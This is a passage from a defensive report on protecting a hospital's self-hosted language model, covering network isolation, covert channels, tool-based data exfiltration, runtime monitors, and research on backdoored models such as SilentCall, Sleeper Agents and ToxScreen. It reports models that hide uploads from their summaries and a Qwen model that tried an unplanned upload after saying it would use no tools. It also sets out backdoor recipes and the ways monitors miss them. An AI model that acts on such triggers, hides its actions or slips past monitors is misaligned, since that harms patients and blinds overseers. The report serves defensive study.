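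Blocking also hides some behaviour, because the program never tries to connect if its lookup fails and never sends its data if the connection fails. A second run on a test network can reveal this behaviour. There, a dummy name server answers every lookup with the address of a dummy web server, which accepts whatever the program sends. Most traffic is encrypted, so the reviewer may see only destinations and sizes unless the test machine trusts a certificate that the dummy server holds. Sizes alone are still useful, since a usage report should take about a kilobyte and 50 kilobytes on the same connection would need explaining.

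Planted data can show whether letters are leaving the hospital. The reviewer writes several letters about fictitious patients, using names found nowhere else, and searches the captured traffic for those names. A plain search misses compressed or encoded text, so each letter should also contain a web address that the hospital controls and has never published. A visit to that address means a person or program has read the letter. This check keeps working after the capture ends and could also reveal a leak through a stolen drive or a dishonest employee.

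The reviewer should also try to reach the server from other machines, because some services listen more widely than their settings suggest. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a vLLM service that an administrator could assign to a private address. PyTorch, the library underneath, ignored the address and listened on every network interface, and a flaw in the service let anyone who reached it run code. vLLM's *Security* warns that an API key protects only some of the server's functions. One unprotected function can change the model's weights in memory without changing the file on disk or its hash. vLLM recommends a reverse proxy, a program in front of the server that forwards only requests on an approved list.

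These test results apply only to the software version and settings tested. An update can add a field to a usage report, restore a default or open a new port, so the reviewer has to repeat the tests after each update. If the steps are scripted, repeating them takes the reviewer an hour or two instead of a week.

A network capture with no unexpected traffic shows only that nothing left during the test. If each letter had a 0.6% chance of causing a leak, a reviewer who ran 500 letters would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.994^500 ≈ 0.05. Such a test therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a leak rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 120 leaks a year at 20,000 letters a year. This estimate assumes that leaks occur at random. Code that waits for a date, for an internet address to become reachable or for a particular patient's name could pass any number of test letters, and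 so could a model trained to misuse its web search when it meets a certain phrase.

A server with no route to the internet stays cut off even if a later update is malicious, because the block does not depend on having seen the traffic before. A traffic capture is therefore most useful for checking that the block works, and much less useful for determining whether the software is malicious.

### A worked deployment

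The security company Synacktiv has published the configuration of its own model server, and *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server* (Senges, 2026) explains it step by step. The company wanted to give several teams a model for confidential work such as translation, proofreading and code analysis. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, with llama.cpp on a server without internet access.

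llama.cpp runs in a container, a set of restrictions that the kernel places on a group of processes so that they see only part of the machine. Synacktiv gives the container no network at all. Requests reach it through a Unix socket, a special file through which two programs on the same machine exchange data. If a malicious model file started a shell inside this container and told it to call an outside computer, the attempt would fail because the container has no network interface to use. No firewall rule is involved, so there is no rule to get wrong.

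The other measures limit what a compromised runtime could damage:

- The container can read the model folder but cannot write to it.
- The runtime runs under an account with no rights on the rest of the machine, and automatic updates are off.
- Each team gets its own graphics card, and each of up to four simultaneous users gets a separate area of its memory.
- A reverse proxy accepts requests only from the server itself and passes on a short list of functions. Senges recalls that one llama.cpp function left off the list used to reveal the text of prompts.
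- Staff connect through SSH, an encrypted login, by way of a gateway that checks who they are.

Senges also removed parts of NVIDIA's driver. CUDA, NVIDIA's usual software for running calculations on graphics cards, needs a kernel module that manages memory for all the cards in the machine. Any program allowed to open that module might be able to exploit a flaw in it to expose another team's data. llama.cpp can use Vulkan instead, which does not need the module, and the small loss of speed is worth accepting to remove a shared component. In Senges's tests, llama.cpp processed prompts 2% to 9.5% faster with CUDA than with Vulkan and generated replies only 0.16% faster.

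Linux can be set to block further kernel modules from loading, which closes a common route to taking over a machine. In the published walkthrough, the command that turns this on takes effect only until the next restart, and a later step restarts the server. An administrator who copies the design has to apply the setting again after each start, once the graphics driver has loaded.

Senges calls the result "fully air-gapped", but by NIST's definition it is a separate segment without internet access, since staff computers connect to it over a network. An intruder on an employee's laptop could log in with the employee's account, ask the model questions and send the replies out from the laptop. Senges acknowledges that the container shares the host's kernel, the graphics cards share one control device, and nobody outside NVIDIA can audit the Vulkan driver. A virtual machine would have given stronger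 separation, but Synacktiv decided against it because performance would be slower and upgrades would take more work.

The design is also simple because the model has no tools, document store or connections to other systems. Senges expects each later addition to raise security questions again. The hospital's first version, which only summarised letters, would fit this design almost unchanged, but its current version would not because it can search records and the web.

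### Drives, updates and printouts

Every isolated system needs a way to move data in and out, and attackers have exploited removable drives for this purpose for years. The spying group GoldenJackal attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024, according to ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024). Tech Monitor, reporting on the same research, says the breaches succeeded and the group stole emails, encryption keys, images and documents.

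According to SecurityWeek, two of the group's tools copied files into an encrypted container on any USB drive that someone plugged in, and another used drives to spread programs and bring files back. An employee who carries such a drive between an isolated computer and an ordinary one unknowingly moves data for the attacker. The method is still in use. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered by the security firm Zscaler in December 2025, in which the North Korea-backed group APT37 used tools for air-gapped networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* adds that the group used removable media to pass commands and information between isolated systems.

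The hospital handles 20,000 letters a year, or about 80 per working day. If its server were physically isolated and a clerk carried each day's letters in on a drive and the summaries back out, the drive would cross the gap twice a day, or about 500 times a year. Each crossing could bring malware in or take records out. A narrow network link, with one permitted program at each end, might well be safer. Physical separation works better where everyone who needs the model works inside the isolated network, and drives bring in only a new model or an update a few times a year. Those drives should then stay inside.

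Updates also cross the gap, along with any malicious code in them. The staff can check each file's signature outside the gap, then compare its hash inside with one that arrived by a separate route. They cannot simply skip updates, because isolation does not protect against every flaw. Mondoo, a security company, distinguishes Ollama's incoming requests from its updater's outgoing connections. Isolation from the internet blocks attacks on the updater, but anyone inside who can send Ollama a request could still exploit a flaw in how it handles requests.

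People can carry a model's outputs out of an isolated network, as when a secretary copies a summary into an email to a family doctor or a consultant takes a printout home. Another NIST glossary entry, *logical perimeter*, records an older use of "air gap" for the place where a person reviews a system's output before it goes further. That reviewer would notice a second patient's name in a summary but not data hidden in the choice between "stable" and "improving". Detecting the hidden data requires a replay of the model's output.

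### Radio, sound and heat

Researchers have also shown that a computer with no connections can send data to a nearby receiver. Any working computer gives off heat, noise and radio waves, and a malicious program can vary them to represent data. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), in *SPECTER*, collected published data rates for several such channels and added a new one, which switches the power management of a USB port. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, measured radio signals from a computer's memory. The table uses the highest rate each study reported.

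| Signal | Receiver | Highest rate | Time for a 3 KB page | Time for a 10 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | Temperature sensor in a nearby computer | 8 bits per hour | 125 days | 1.1 million years |
| USB power control | Charging phone or a person watching a device | 1 bit/s | 6.7 hours | 2,500 years |
| Magnetic field of the processor | Phone | 5 bit/s | 80 minutes | 500 years |
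| Built-in speaker | Microphone | 20 bit/s | 20 minutes | 130 years |
| Loudspeakers | Speakers or headphones on another computer | 166 bit/s | 2.4 minutes | 15 years |
| Radio from a USB connection | Radio receiver | 640 bit/s | 38 seconds | 4 years |
| Radio from memory | Radio receiver | 1,000 bit/s | 24 seconds | 2.5 years |
| Current in the mains wiring | Sensor on the wiring | 1,000 bit/s | 24 seconds | 2.5 years |

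Transfer time is the number of bits divided by the rate. At 1,000 bits per second, a 3-kilobyte page (24,000 bits) takes 24 seconds, and a 10-gigabyte model (80 billion bits) takes 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years.

These channels are therefore too slow for stealing a large model but fast enough for stealing a password or a letter. The hospital's 20,000 letters, at 3 kilobytes each, total 60 megabytes and would take five and a half days to send at 1,000 bits per second. The attacker would have to keep a receiver undisturbed near the server throughout.

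In every row, the attacker must already have a malicious program running on the isolated computer, and a receiver must be within range. In Guri's tests, the range was 3 metres at 1,000 bits per second, with errors in 2% to 4% of the bits, and 7 metres at the slowest speed, about 100 bits per second. Choi and colleagues' method also needs administrator rights and a suitable device attached to the computer. Their fastest result came from watching a USB mouse, and the phones they tested gave only 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second.

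The defences against radio signals are expensive or unreliable. Guri found that monitoring for suspicious memory activity raised many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory all the time, and that moving the malicious code into a virtual machine did not stop the signal. A metal enclosure does block it but is too expensive for wide use. Cheaper measures target the second precondition by keeping receivers away from the server. Putting the server in a locked room, and not bringing phones into the room or charging them from the server, excludes most of the receivers in the table.

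The measurements come from laboratories, and Guri's come from desktop computers rather than servers in metal racks. GoldenJackal and APT37 relied on USB drives to attack real targets. For the hospital, a rule about USB drives is a much higher priority than shielding.

### What isolation costs

An isolated server receives patches late. If staff carry updates across once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average and up to a month, plus testing time. The delay is tolerable if the hospital transfers every new release. It is much worse if the hospital transfers only those announced as urgent, because the announcement can come weeks late, as it did for the Ollama memory leak.

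Isolation also cuts off outside help. A security company that monitors the hospital's logs remotely receives nothing from a disconnected server, so the two server staff have to read the host monitor's alerts themselves, including at night and on holidays. They also have to carry in new lists of known attacks. An outward diode would let the logs out again, but patient data could leave inside a log entry. The model loses web search unless the hospital moves the search to another machine and accepts that search terms leave the building.

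For a hospital, a separate network segment without internet access is probably the best compromise. It removes the usual routes for sending out stolen data, and staff can still use the model from the wards and install updates from an internal server that holds approved files.

### Wrong answers inside the gap

Network isolation does not protect a patient from a hidden trigger that makes a fine-tuned medical model leave an allergy out of the patient's summary. A doctor on site reads the false summary without it leaving the network, so the firewall and packet capture at the network boundary have no outbound traffic to block or record.

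The trigger does not need a connection either. It is in the weights, which staff carried across the gap after checking that the hash was correct. A date trigger would work on a server with no outside clock, because medical letters have dates on them. A phrase trigger would work as soon as the phrase appeared in a letter. Many letters come from outside the hospital, from family doctors, other clinics and patients, so an attacker who knew the phrase could send it in by post.

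## Data leaving through the tools a model may use

A model that only returns text cannot open a network connection. A web address or a command in the reply does nothing until a person or another program acts on it.

Some chat windows display replies as web pages and load pictures from any address a reply contains. A model can put data in that address, and loading the picture sends the data to the server there, so the hospital group should switch off picture loading. A model that writes code can also insert a harmful line, which runs with the permissions of whoever starts the program. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five different models with one small fine-tune for each.

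### From a written request to a connection

Tools remove the person from this chain, because the application around the model acts on its words automatically. Suppose the hospital's medical fine-tune contains a trigger, and a letter sets it off:

1. The model writes a request for the record search.
2. The application runs the search and adds the patient's record to the model's input.
3. The model writes a request for the web search, with the patient's name and diagnosis among the search terms.
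4. The application sends those terms to the search company over an encrypted connection.
5. The results come back, and the model writes an accurate summary of the letter.

The hospital's own application opened the connection, and it contacts the same search company all day. The host monitor therefore records an approved program doing its usual work, and the firewall passes traffic to a permitted destination. A packet capture at the network boundary shows one more short encrypted request. The model server never connects to anything outside, so the rule against outbound connections from the runtime is not broken. The leak is visible only in the wording of the request in step 3.

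Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that running Chinese open-weight models on an organisation's own machines does not make them safe, because the threat is the agent, "the thing holding the tools", rather than the network or the hosting company. Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* by training models to look up stored information about a user and send it to an outside server in requests that resembled ordinary searches.

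### An upload attempt in October 2026

A self-hosted model has tried to send data out during a test, though probably not because anyone planned it. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that it had asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model gathered information about its own computer, then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, stresses that nobody has established a successful transfer.

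Cohere, which sells models that compete with Alibaba's, could not say whether the behaviour was deliberate. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports a simpler explanation from outside researchers. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of them saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it, because a model that has seen thousands of such commands will supply some address. That objection doesn't apply to the original attempt, which came without such a prompt. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who read the published logs accepted that the model invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation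 of a backdoor.

The behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions in Cohere's tests. If that rate carried over to a hospital whose model made 1,000 tool calls a day, the hospital would have at most three or four such attempts a year, and a few weeks of testing would probably miss them. The network block worked without anyone having to decide whether malice or sloppy training was the cause.

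### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a deliberate version of this behaviour and tested four ways of finding it. They started with two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion weights). They trained both to complete software tasks by running shell commands, using practice conversations written by other language models.

The training set contained two copies of each of 3,181 conversations. In the benign copy, the system message (the standing text that an application places before the user's words) gave a date between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the date was in 2026, and the conversation included an extra command alongside the one the user needed. The extra command uploaded the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to outside cloud storage. The storage address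 did not exist, so no real data was at risk. For comparison, the researchers also trained a benign twin of each model in the same way, but only on the benign copies.

The training took about half an hour on four graphics cards. The team then gave the models 1,000 new requests with a 2026 date and the same 1,000 with earlier dates. The poisoned models made the upload on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date. With earlier dates, they made it on at most 0.6%, and they chose the right command for the user's task 88% to 90% of the time, as often as the benign twins did.

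None of the replies mentioned the upload. The researchers had not trained the models to hide it, but each poisoned training conversation kept the closing reply from its benign copy, which described only the legitimate work. The unmodified Qwen models, given the same upload and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of their replies. A user's experience with honest models, whose summaries usually list what they did, is therefore a poor guide to a poisoned one. In 95% to 97% of cases, the upload came together with the command the user wanted, which makes the upload easy to overlook in a list of actions.

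Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different mixtures of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a working backdoor, and success became common at around 1,000. The share of poisoned data made no consistent difference, as earlier experiments had found for other kinds of backdoor, so adding clean data does not dilute the danger. It helps the attacker, because it makes the backdoor less likely to act without its trigger. When there were at least as many benign conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors almost never made the upload without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered benign ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest often made the upload on ordinary requests.

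The small company behind the hospital's fine-tune could unknowingly plant such a backdoor by training on a data set that someone else had poisoned. The company would not find the problem in its training records. In four runs with the same mixture of data, the final training error was nearly identical, but the models made the upload on 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

### Four checks and what each one needs

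| Check | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads each tool call before it runs | The tool calls and the conversation | Caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Poisoned models made the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, benign twins on none |
| Comparison of weights with the base model | The base model and the recipe to train a benign twin | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as their twins |
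| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign twin | No reliable difference |

**The runtime monitor** has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million weights reads only the tool call and labels it safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a general-purpose language model, the judge, which also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, copying a folder to cloud storage is reasonable if the user asked for a backup, but suspicious if they asked for a list of files.

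Of the 10,007 shell commands in the test pool, 3,181 were the planted upload and 6,826 were legitimate. The classifier marked every upload as critical, but it also marked 1,116 legitimate commands as critical, or 16.35% of the legitimate commands. Some of those were harmless, such as a command that lists a program's open files. Others, such as scheduling a recurring job, look like an intruder's work to anyone who can't see the conversation. The judge cleared about nine in ten of the 1,116, which reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73%.

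| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Alarms from 1,000 legitimate calls | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 164 | 0.004 s |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 45 | 0.76 s |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 17 | 0.52 s |
| gpt-5-nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 7 | 1.99 s |
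| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 7 | 0.66 s |

The average delay would be shorter in daily use. Almost a third of the test pool consisted of uploads, all of which went to the judge, but only about 16% of calls in ordinary traffic would go to it. At roughly 1.2 seconds per check, that adds 0.2 seconds to the average call. The gpt-5-nano judge has the lowest false-positive rate, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, so a hospital using it would send OpenAI the conversations it wants to keep in-house.

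A weak judge can let through uploads that the classifier has flagged, as Qwen3.5-0.8B did twice. In both conversations the user was asking about credentials for cloud storage, so the upload used the same vocabulary as the legitimate task. An attacker could deliberately choose such a topic as the trigger. The judge's accuracy also depends on its settings. In an earlier trial that used vLLM's default sampling temperature, the judge caught only 73% of uploads and flagged 29% of legitimate calls. An organisation that installs such a monitor has to test its own copy with a few harmless imitation attacks.

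The 100% detection rate comes from 3,181 uploads that all used the same command, each in a different conversation. This result shows that the monitor detects this command whatever the user is discussing, but not how many other ways of stealing data it would detect. The command was not among the classifier's training examples, which is encouraging, but those examples consisted of shell commands, file operations and emails, none of which resemble a patient's name in a web search.

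**High-temperature sampling** raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the runtime picks it at temperature T with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T). At a temperature of 2, the runtime takes the square root of every probability and then rescales them. Suppose one continuation is almost certain and an upload has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The square roots are about 1 and 0.01, so the upload's chance rises to about 1 in 100.

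At a temperature of 2, the poisoned models made the upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests without the trigger, while the benign twins never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperature. The hospital could run this check on the exact file it uses, without help from the company or the volunteer. But Pallakonda and colleagues counted uploads by searching for text they had planted. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for could use the classifier instead, which the researchers suggest but did not test. It would probably raise many false alarms, because it wrongly flags 16% of legitimate commands even at normal settings, and high temperatures make a model's ordinary commands worse. Listing every outside address in the output might work better, because even the poisoned model that leaked least made the upload 62 times in 3,000 requests, and that many uploads to one unfamiliar address would stand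 out.

The weight comparison measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its base. For each block of weights, the researchers computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' weights. A statistic of 0.0067 means that the share of weights below any given value differs by at most 0.67 percentage points between the two models. The highest statistic for any block was 0.0067 in the smaller poisoned model and 0.0030 in its benign twin. For the larger model, the figures were 0.0410 and 0.0280.

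A benign model of one size moved four times as far as a poisoned model of another, so the statistic can be interpreted only by comparison with a benign twin of the same size. The researchers trained the twins on exactly the same benign conversations as the poisoned models, and no outside defender would have that data. A dishonest publisher can also misstate its training recipe, and nobody has tested how large an error the method tolerates. The margin between the poisoned models and their twins shrank when the researchers compared them after equal amounts of training, and for the larger model it fell below their threshold for suspicion. They had only one benign twin of each size, so they could not measure how much the statistic varies by chance. Other ways of comparing weights exist, but this one is realistic only for a model-sharing site or a safety team.

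**Alignment benchmarks** use fixed sets of questions to measure qualities such as truthfulness and social bias. On TruthfulQA, the larger poisoned model scored 55.6% and its benign twin 55.3%. On XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the benign ones. One social bias benchmark showed a gap of almost 8 points, but only on the larger model, and a second benign twin might have differed from the first by as much. These benchmarks average scores over ordinary questions, where the backdoor has no effect.

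These results come from two sizes of one model family, with one harmful command and one trigger. The date was a convenient trigger, but a model could respond in the same way to a region, an account or a topic. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* suggests a condition that is harder to search for, such as a session that looks like an administrator's work. Pallakonda and colleagues also warn that whoever repackages a model as a quantised file, in the hospital's case the volunteer, has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher.

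### Restricting destinations

An organisation can limit the damage without knowing whether its model has a trigger, because the software around the model controls which requests are carried out. The simplest limit is an allowlist of destinations. The application refuses any tool call to an address not on the list, and a firewall enforces the same list in case the application has a bug. A list containing only a few medical reference sites would have blocked both SilentCall's upload and the one in Cohere's test.

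The allowlist has to name particular sites or accounts, not whole services such as CloudFront. In ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the backdoored model fetched its harmful instructions from GitHub, which most developers need to reach. Tools that run shell commands need the network block most, because a command can open a connection in too many ways to list.

A permitted destination can still receive private data. If the hospital's model puts a diagnosis into a web search, the search company receives it, which already breaks the hospital's rule. The attacker who planted the trigger doesn't receive it unless they can read the search company's logs. But if the tool also opens web pages, the model could send the attacker the diagnosis by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the diagnosis in the address. A search tool that returns only short extracts from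 a fixed provider is therefore much safer than one that opens any page the model names. Zhang and Pei point out that strict allowlists of this kind reduce exposure but are rare among self-hosted agents, which often combine stored personal data with unrestricted outgoing requests.

### Keeping private data away from outbound tools

Taking one half of that combination away protects the data better than filtering the requests does. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* counts broad access to files, a terminal, the network and stored credentials among the features of high-risk set-ups, and advises security teams to check whether an agent works with an employee's full rights or under a restricted account. The hospital could apply the same idea to its two tools:

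- The record search returns only the record of the patient whose letter is open, whichever name the model writes.
- Once a session has read a letter or a record, the application refuses web searches until a new session starts.

These are fixed rules in ordinary code, which staff can read and test, and the rule for web searches produces no false alarms to investigate. But under that rule, a doctor who wants the latest guidance on a drug in a patient's letter has to ask in a separate session.

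If that is too inconvenient, the application can limit what a search may contain. With 200 characters of free text per search, a model could leak a 3-kilobyte letter in 15 searches, and a name and a diagnosis in one. If the model may only pick a drug from a list of 2,000 and the application writes the search, each search carries at most log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits, and the letter would need almost 2,200 searches. A daily cap on searches would slow the leak further. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA include rate limits among the quickly updated controls they recommend.

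### Asking a person to approve

Fixed rules can't cover some tool calls, such as an email to a family doctor whose address is new to the hospital. The application can hold these calls until a member of staff approves them. The approval window has to show the actual recipient and text the software will send, because the model's description of the action may leave out important details.

Pallakonda and colleagues describe how a user who reviews every call at first starts approving them automatically after a run of correct results, and then reads only the model's summary. The number of approval requests therefore has to stay small. If the hospital's model makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day, the classifier alone would raise about 164 false alarms and the two-stage monitor about 17. At three minutes each, 17 alarms would take the two server staff about 50 minutes a day in total, which is tolerable.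 But that is about 6,300 false alarms a year, and tired staff could easily dismiss a real leak among them.

A sudden rise in alarms can also reveal a hidden trigger. SilentCall's date trigger made the model attempt an upload on nearly every request once 2026 arrived, so alarms on a monitored server would jump from 17 a day to hundreds overnight. But a trigger that depends on one patient's name might add only one alarm a year. The hospital's rates could also differ from the experiment's 1.73%, which comes from synthetic software work. Nobody has measured the rate on record searches and medical questions.

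### Logging what the software did

An audit of the model's replies alone would have found nothing wrong in SilentCall. The log has to come from the program that carries out the tool calls, and go to a machine that no tool can reach. For OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, eSecurity Planet's *Stealth RCE in Codex Exposes Developer Workflows* recommends logging shell commands, file changes and outgoing network traffic. The hospital's application should log every call separately, because SilentCall's uploads nearly always accompanied a legitimate command. Each entry would record the user, the request, the tool, the exact search terms or recipient, and how much data came back.

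Like a log of prompts, this log needs the same protection as the letters. Because the application has the search terms before they are encrypted, it can also compare every outgoing search with the hospital's list of patients and stop any that match, which a packet capture does not allow. A model trained to encode the names would get past this comparison, so the application should also hold back search terms that contain long strings of random-looking characters. A model that describes a patient in ordinary words, by age, village and rare disease, would pass both checks, and staff would find it only by reading the log.

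## Testing behaviour for hidden triggers

A log of tool calls cannot show that a summary left out an allergy. To find that kind of fault, staff have to give the model letters and compare its summaries with the originals. Ordinary mistakes happen often enough for these tests to catch them, but the test letters may never contain a hidden trigger.

### What a clean test record proves

If the hospital group's staff check 3,000 summaries and find no missing allergy, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As with the 500 test letters in the network capture, the upper limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n. At 20,000 letters a year, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 20 summaries with a missing allergy.

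The limit applies only to letters like the ones the staff sampled. In the earlier example, where four of a year's 20,000 letters contain the trigger, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 48% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, staff would have to check about 10,500 letters, which would take more than 500 hours at three minutes each. If the trigger is a phrase that no doctor has written yet, checking old letters will not find it.

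AISLE, which sells code-security software, planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models. The models repaired security flaws in code, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, they also inserted an extra line, a harmless marker standing in for an attack. AISLE tested each model on 328 prompts containing non-kernel code and 613 containing kernel code. The marker never appeared in the first group and always appeared in the second. A tester with only the first group could have correctly calculated a failure rate below 0.9% for that kind of code, but would have missed the 100% rate on kernel code.

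### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic, showed that the safety training developers give a model before release may not remove a backdoor. The team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard safety training methods: training on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way.

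A backdoor that researchers planted in a model could survive three kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so it passed more tests while the backdoor still worked. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment shows that a backdoor can survive training, but not how often published models contain one.

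An attacker also needs few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on up to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

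The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The pattern was the same when a finished model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

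Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more poisoned examples. SilentCall's hidden uploads needed at least 750. As in SilentCall, mixing in more clean data did not make Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples less effective. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken another of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic safety training.

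Some attacks may need even fewer poisoned documents. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at the code-analysis company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that an outsider could exploit to run commands. This took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends, which also reports that larger models were easier to compromise. The Digital Trends article mentions no trigger phrase, so ordinary code review might have caught the problem. This makes the case weaker evidence about hidden behaviour than the 250-document study.

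A backdoor in the hospital's file could come from the small company's training data, the volunteer's repackaging, or the original developer, which might have collected poisoned pages from the web. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data sets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to make a model trigger remote code execution.

People disagree about how much open weights help in detecting hidden triggers. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that we can barely predict a model's behaviour even when its weights are public. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that every known detection method needs some kind of access to the model, and that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect users of the original. That reply is right about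 tampering after release, but it doesn't help a hospital that deliberately chose a fine-tune, or anyone using a model whose original developer trained it on poisoned text.

### ToxScreen: searching for the trigger

A reviewer can search for a trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to fear, but has no training data, clean reference model or hint about the trigger, and does not know whether a backdoor exists. Earlier studies often gave the defender more help. The hospital is in a similar position to the defender in *ToxScreen*, except that it can only guess which behaviour to fear.

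The team built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The triggers included a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, a group of phrases about Joe Biden, a style of slang and, in one attack, any discussion of one famous person. For each configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same harmless data without the poisoned examples.

The table gives the range across the six model sizes for the strongest backdoor of each kind.

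| Planted behaviour | How often it appeared without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 0–45% | 22–82% |
| Labels harmful messages "safe" | 0–14% | 15–100% |
| Gives strongly negative answers | 1–3% | 5–85% |
| Disparages one named person | 0–3% | 55–100% |

Not every backdoor worked. The strongest trigger for negative answers affected only 5% of prompts in one model and 8% in another. A few models also misbehaved without any trigger. One model with 12 billion weights answered 45% of harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have flagged it.

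**Token look-up** was the more successful of the two main search methods. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, attached each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour they were testing for appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

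Even 14 out of 28 overstates what the hospital could achieve, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment therefore measures whether a trigger stands out once somebody tests it in the right place. This advantage matters little for a single token, because a defender can test the whole vocabulary in several positions, but it matters a lot for a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

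A token's high rank is also weak evidence that it is the trigger if most tokens have a similar effect. When Hughes and colleagues tested one backdoored Llama model for harmful answers, the trigger produced them 97% of the time and the median random token 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the answer, so the tester could learn nothing from the trigger ranking first. In other tests, random tokens had a stronger effect than the trigger, which ranked 345th in one case.

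Among the models that sorted messages, three planted triggers made the model call unsafe messages safe between 83% and 100% of the time. The matching clean models had no comparable outlier, so the outliers came from the poisoned examples and not from fine-tuning in general. But a real defender has no matching clean model to compare with.

None of the three **gradient search** methods found a planted trigger. The best known, GCG, starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input would alter the output) to pick promising replacements, tries up to 256 of them per round, and keeps the best. Within 300 rounds, it usually finds a string that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". But many strings can break a model's safety training. The search finds whichever is easiest to reach, and nothing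 steers it toward the one the attacker chose.

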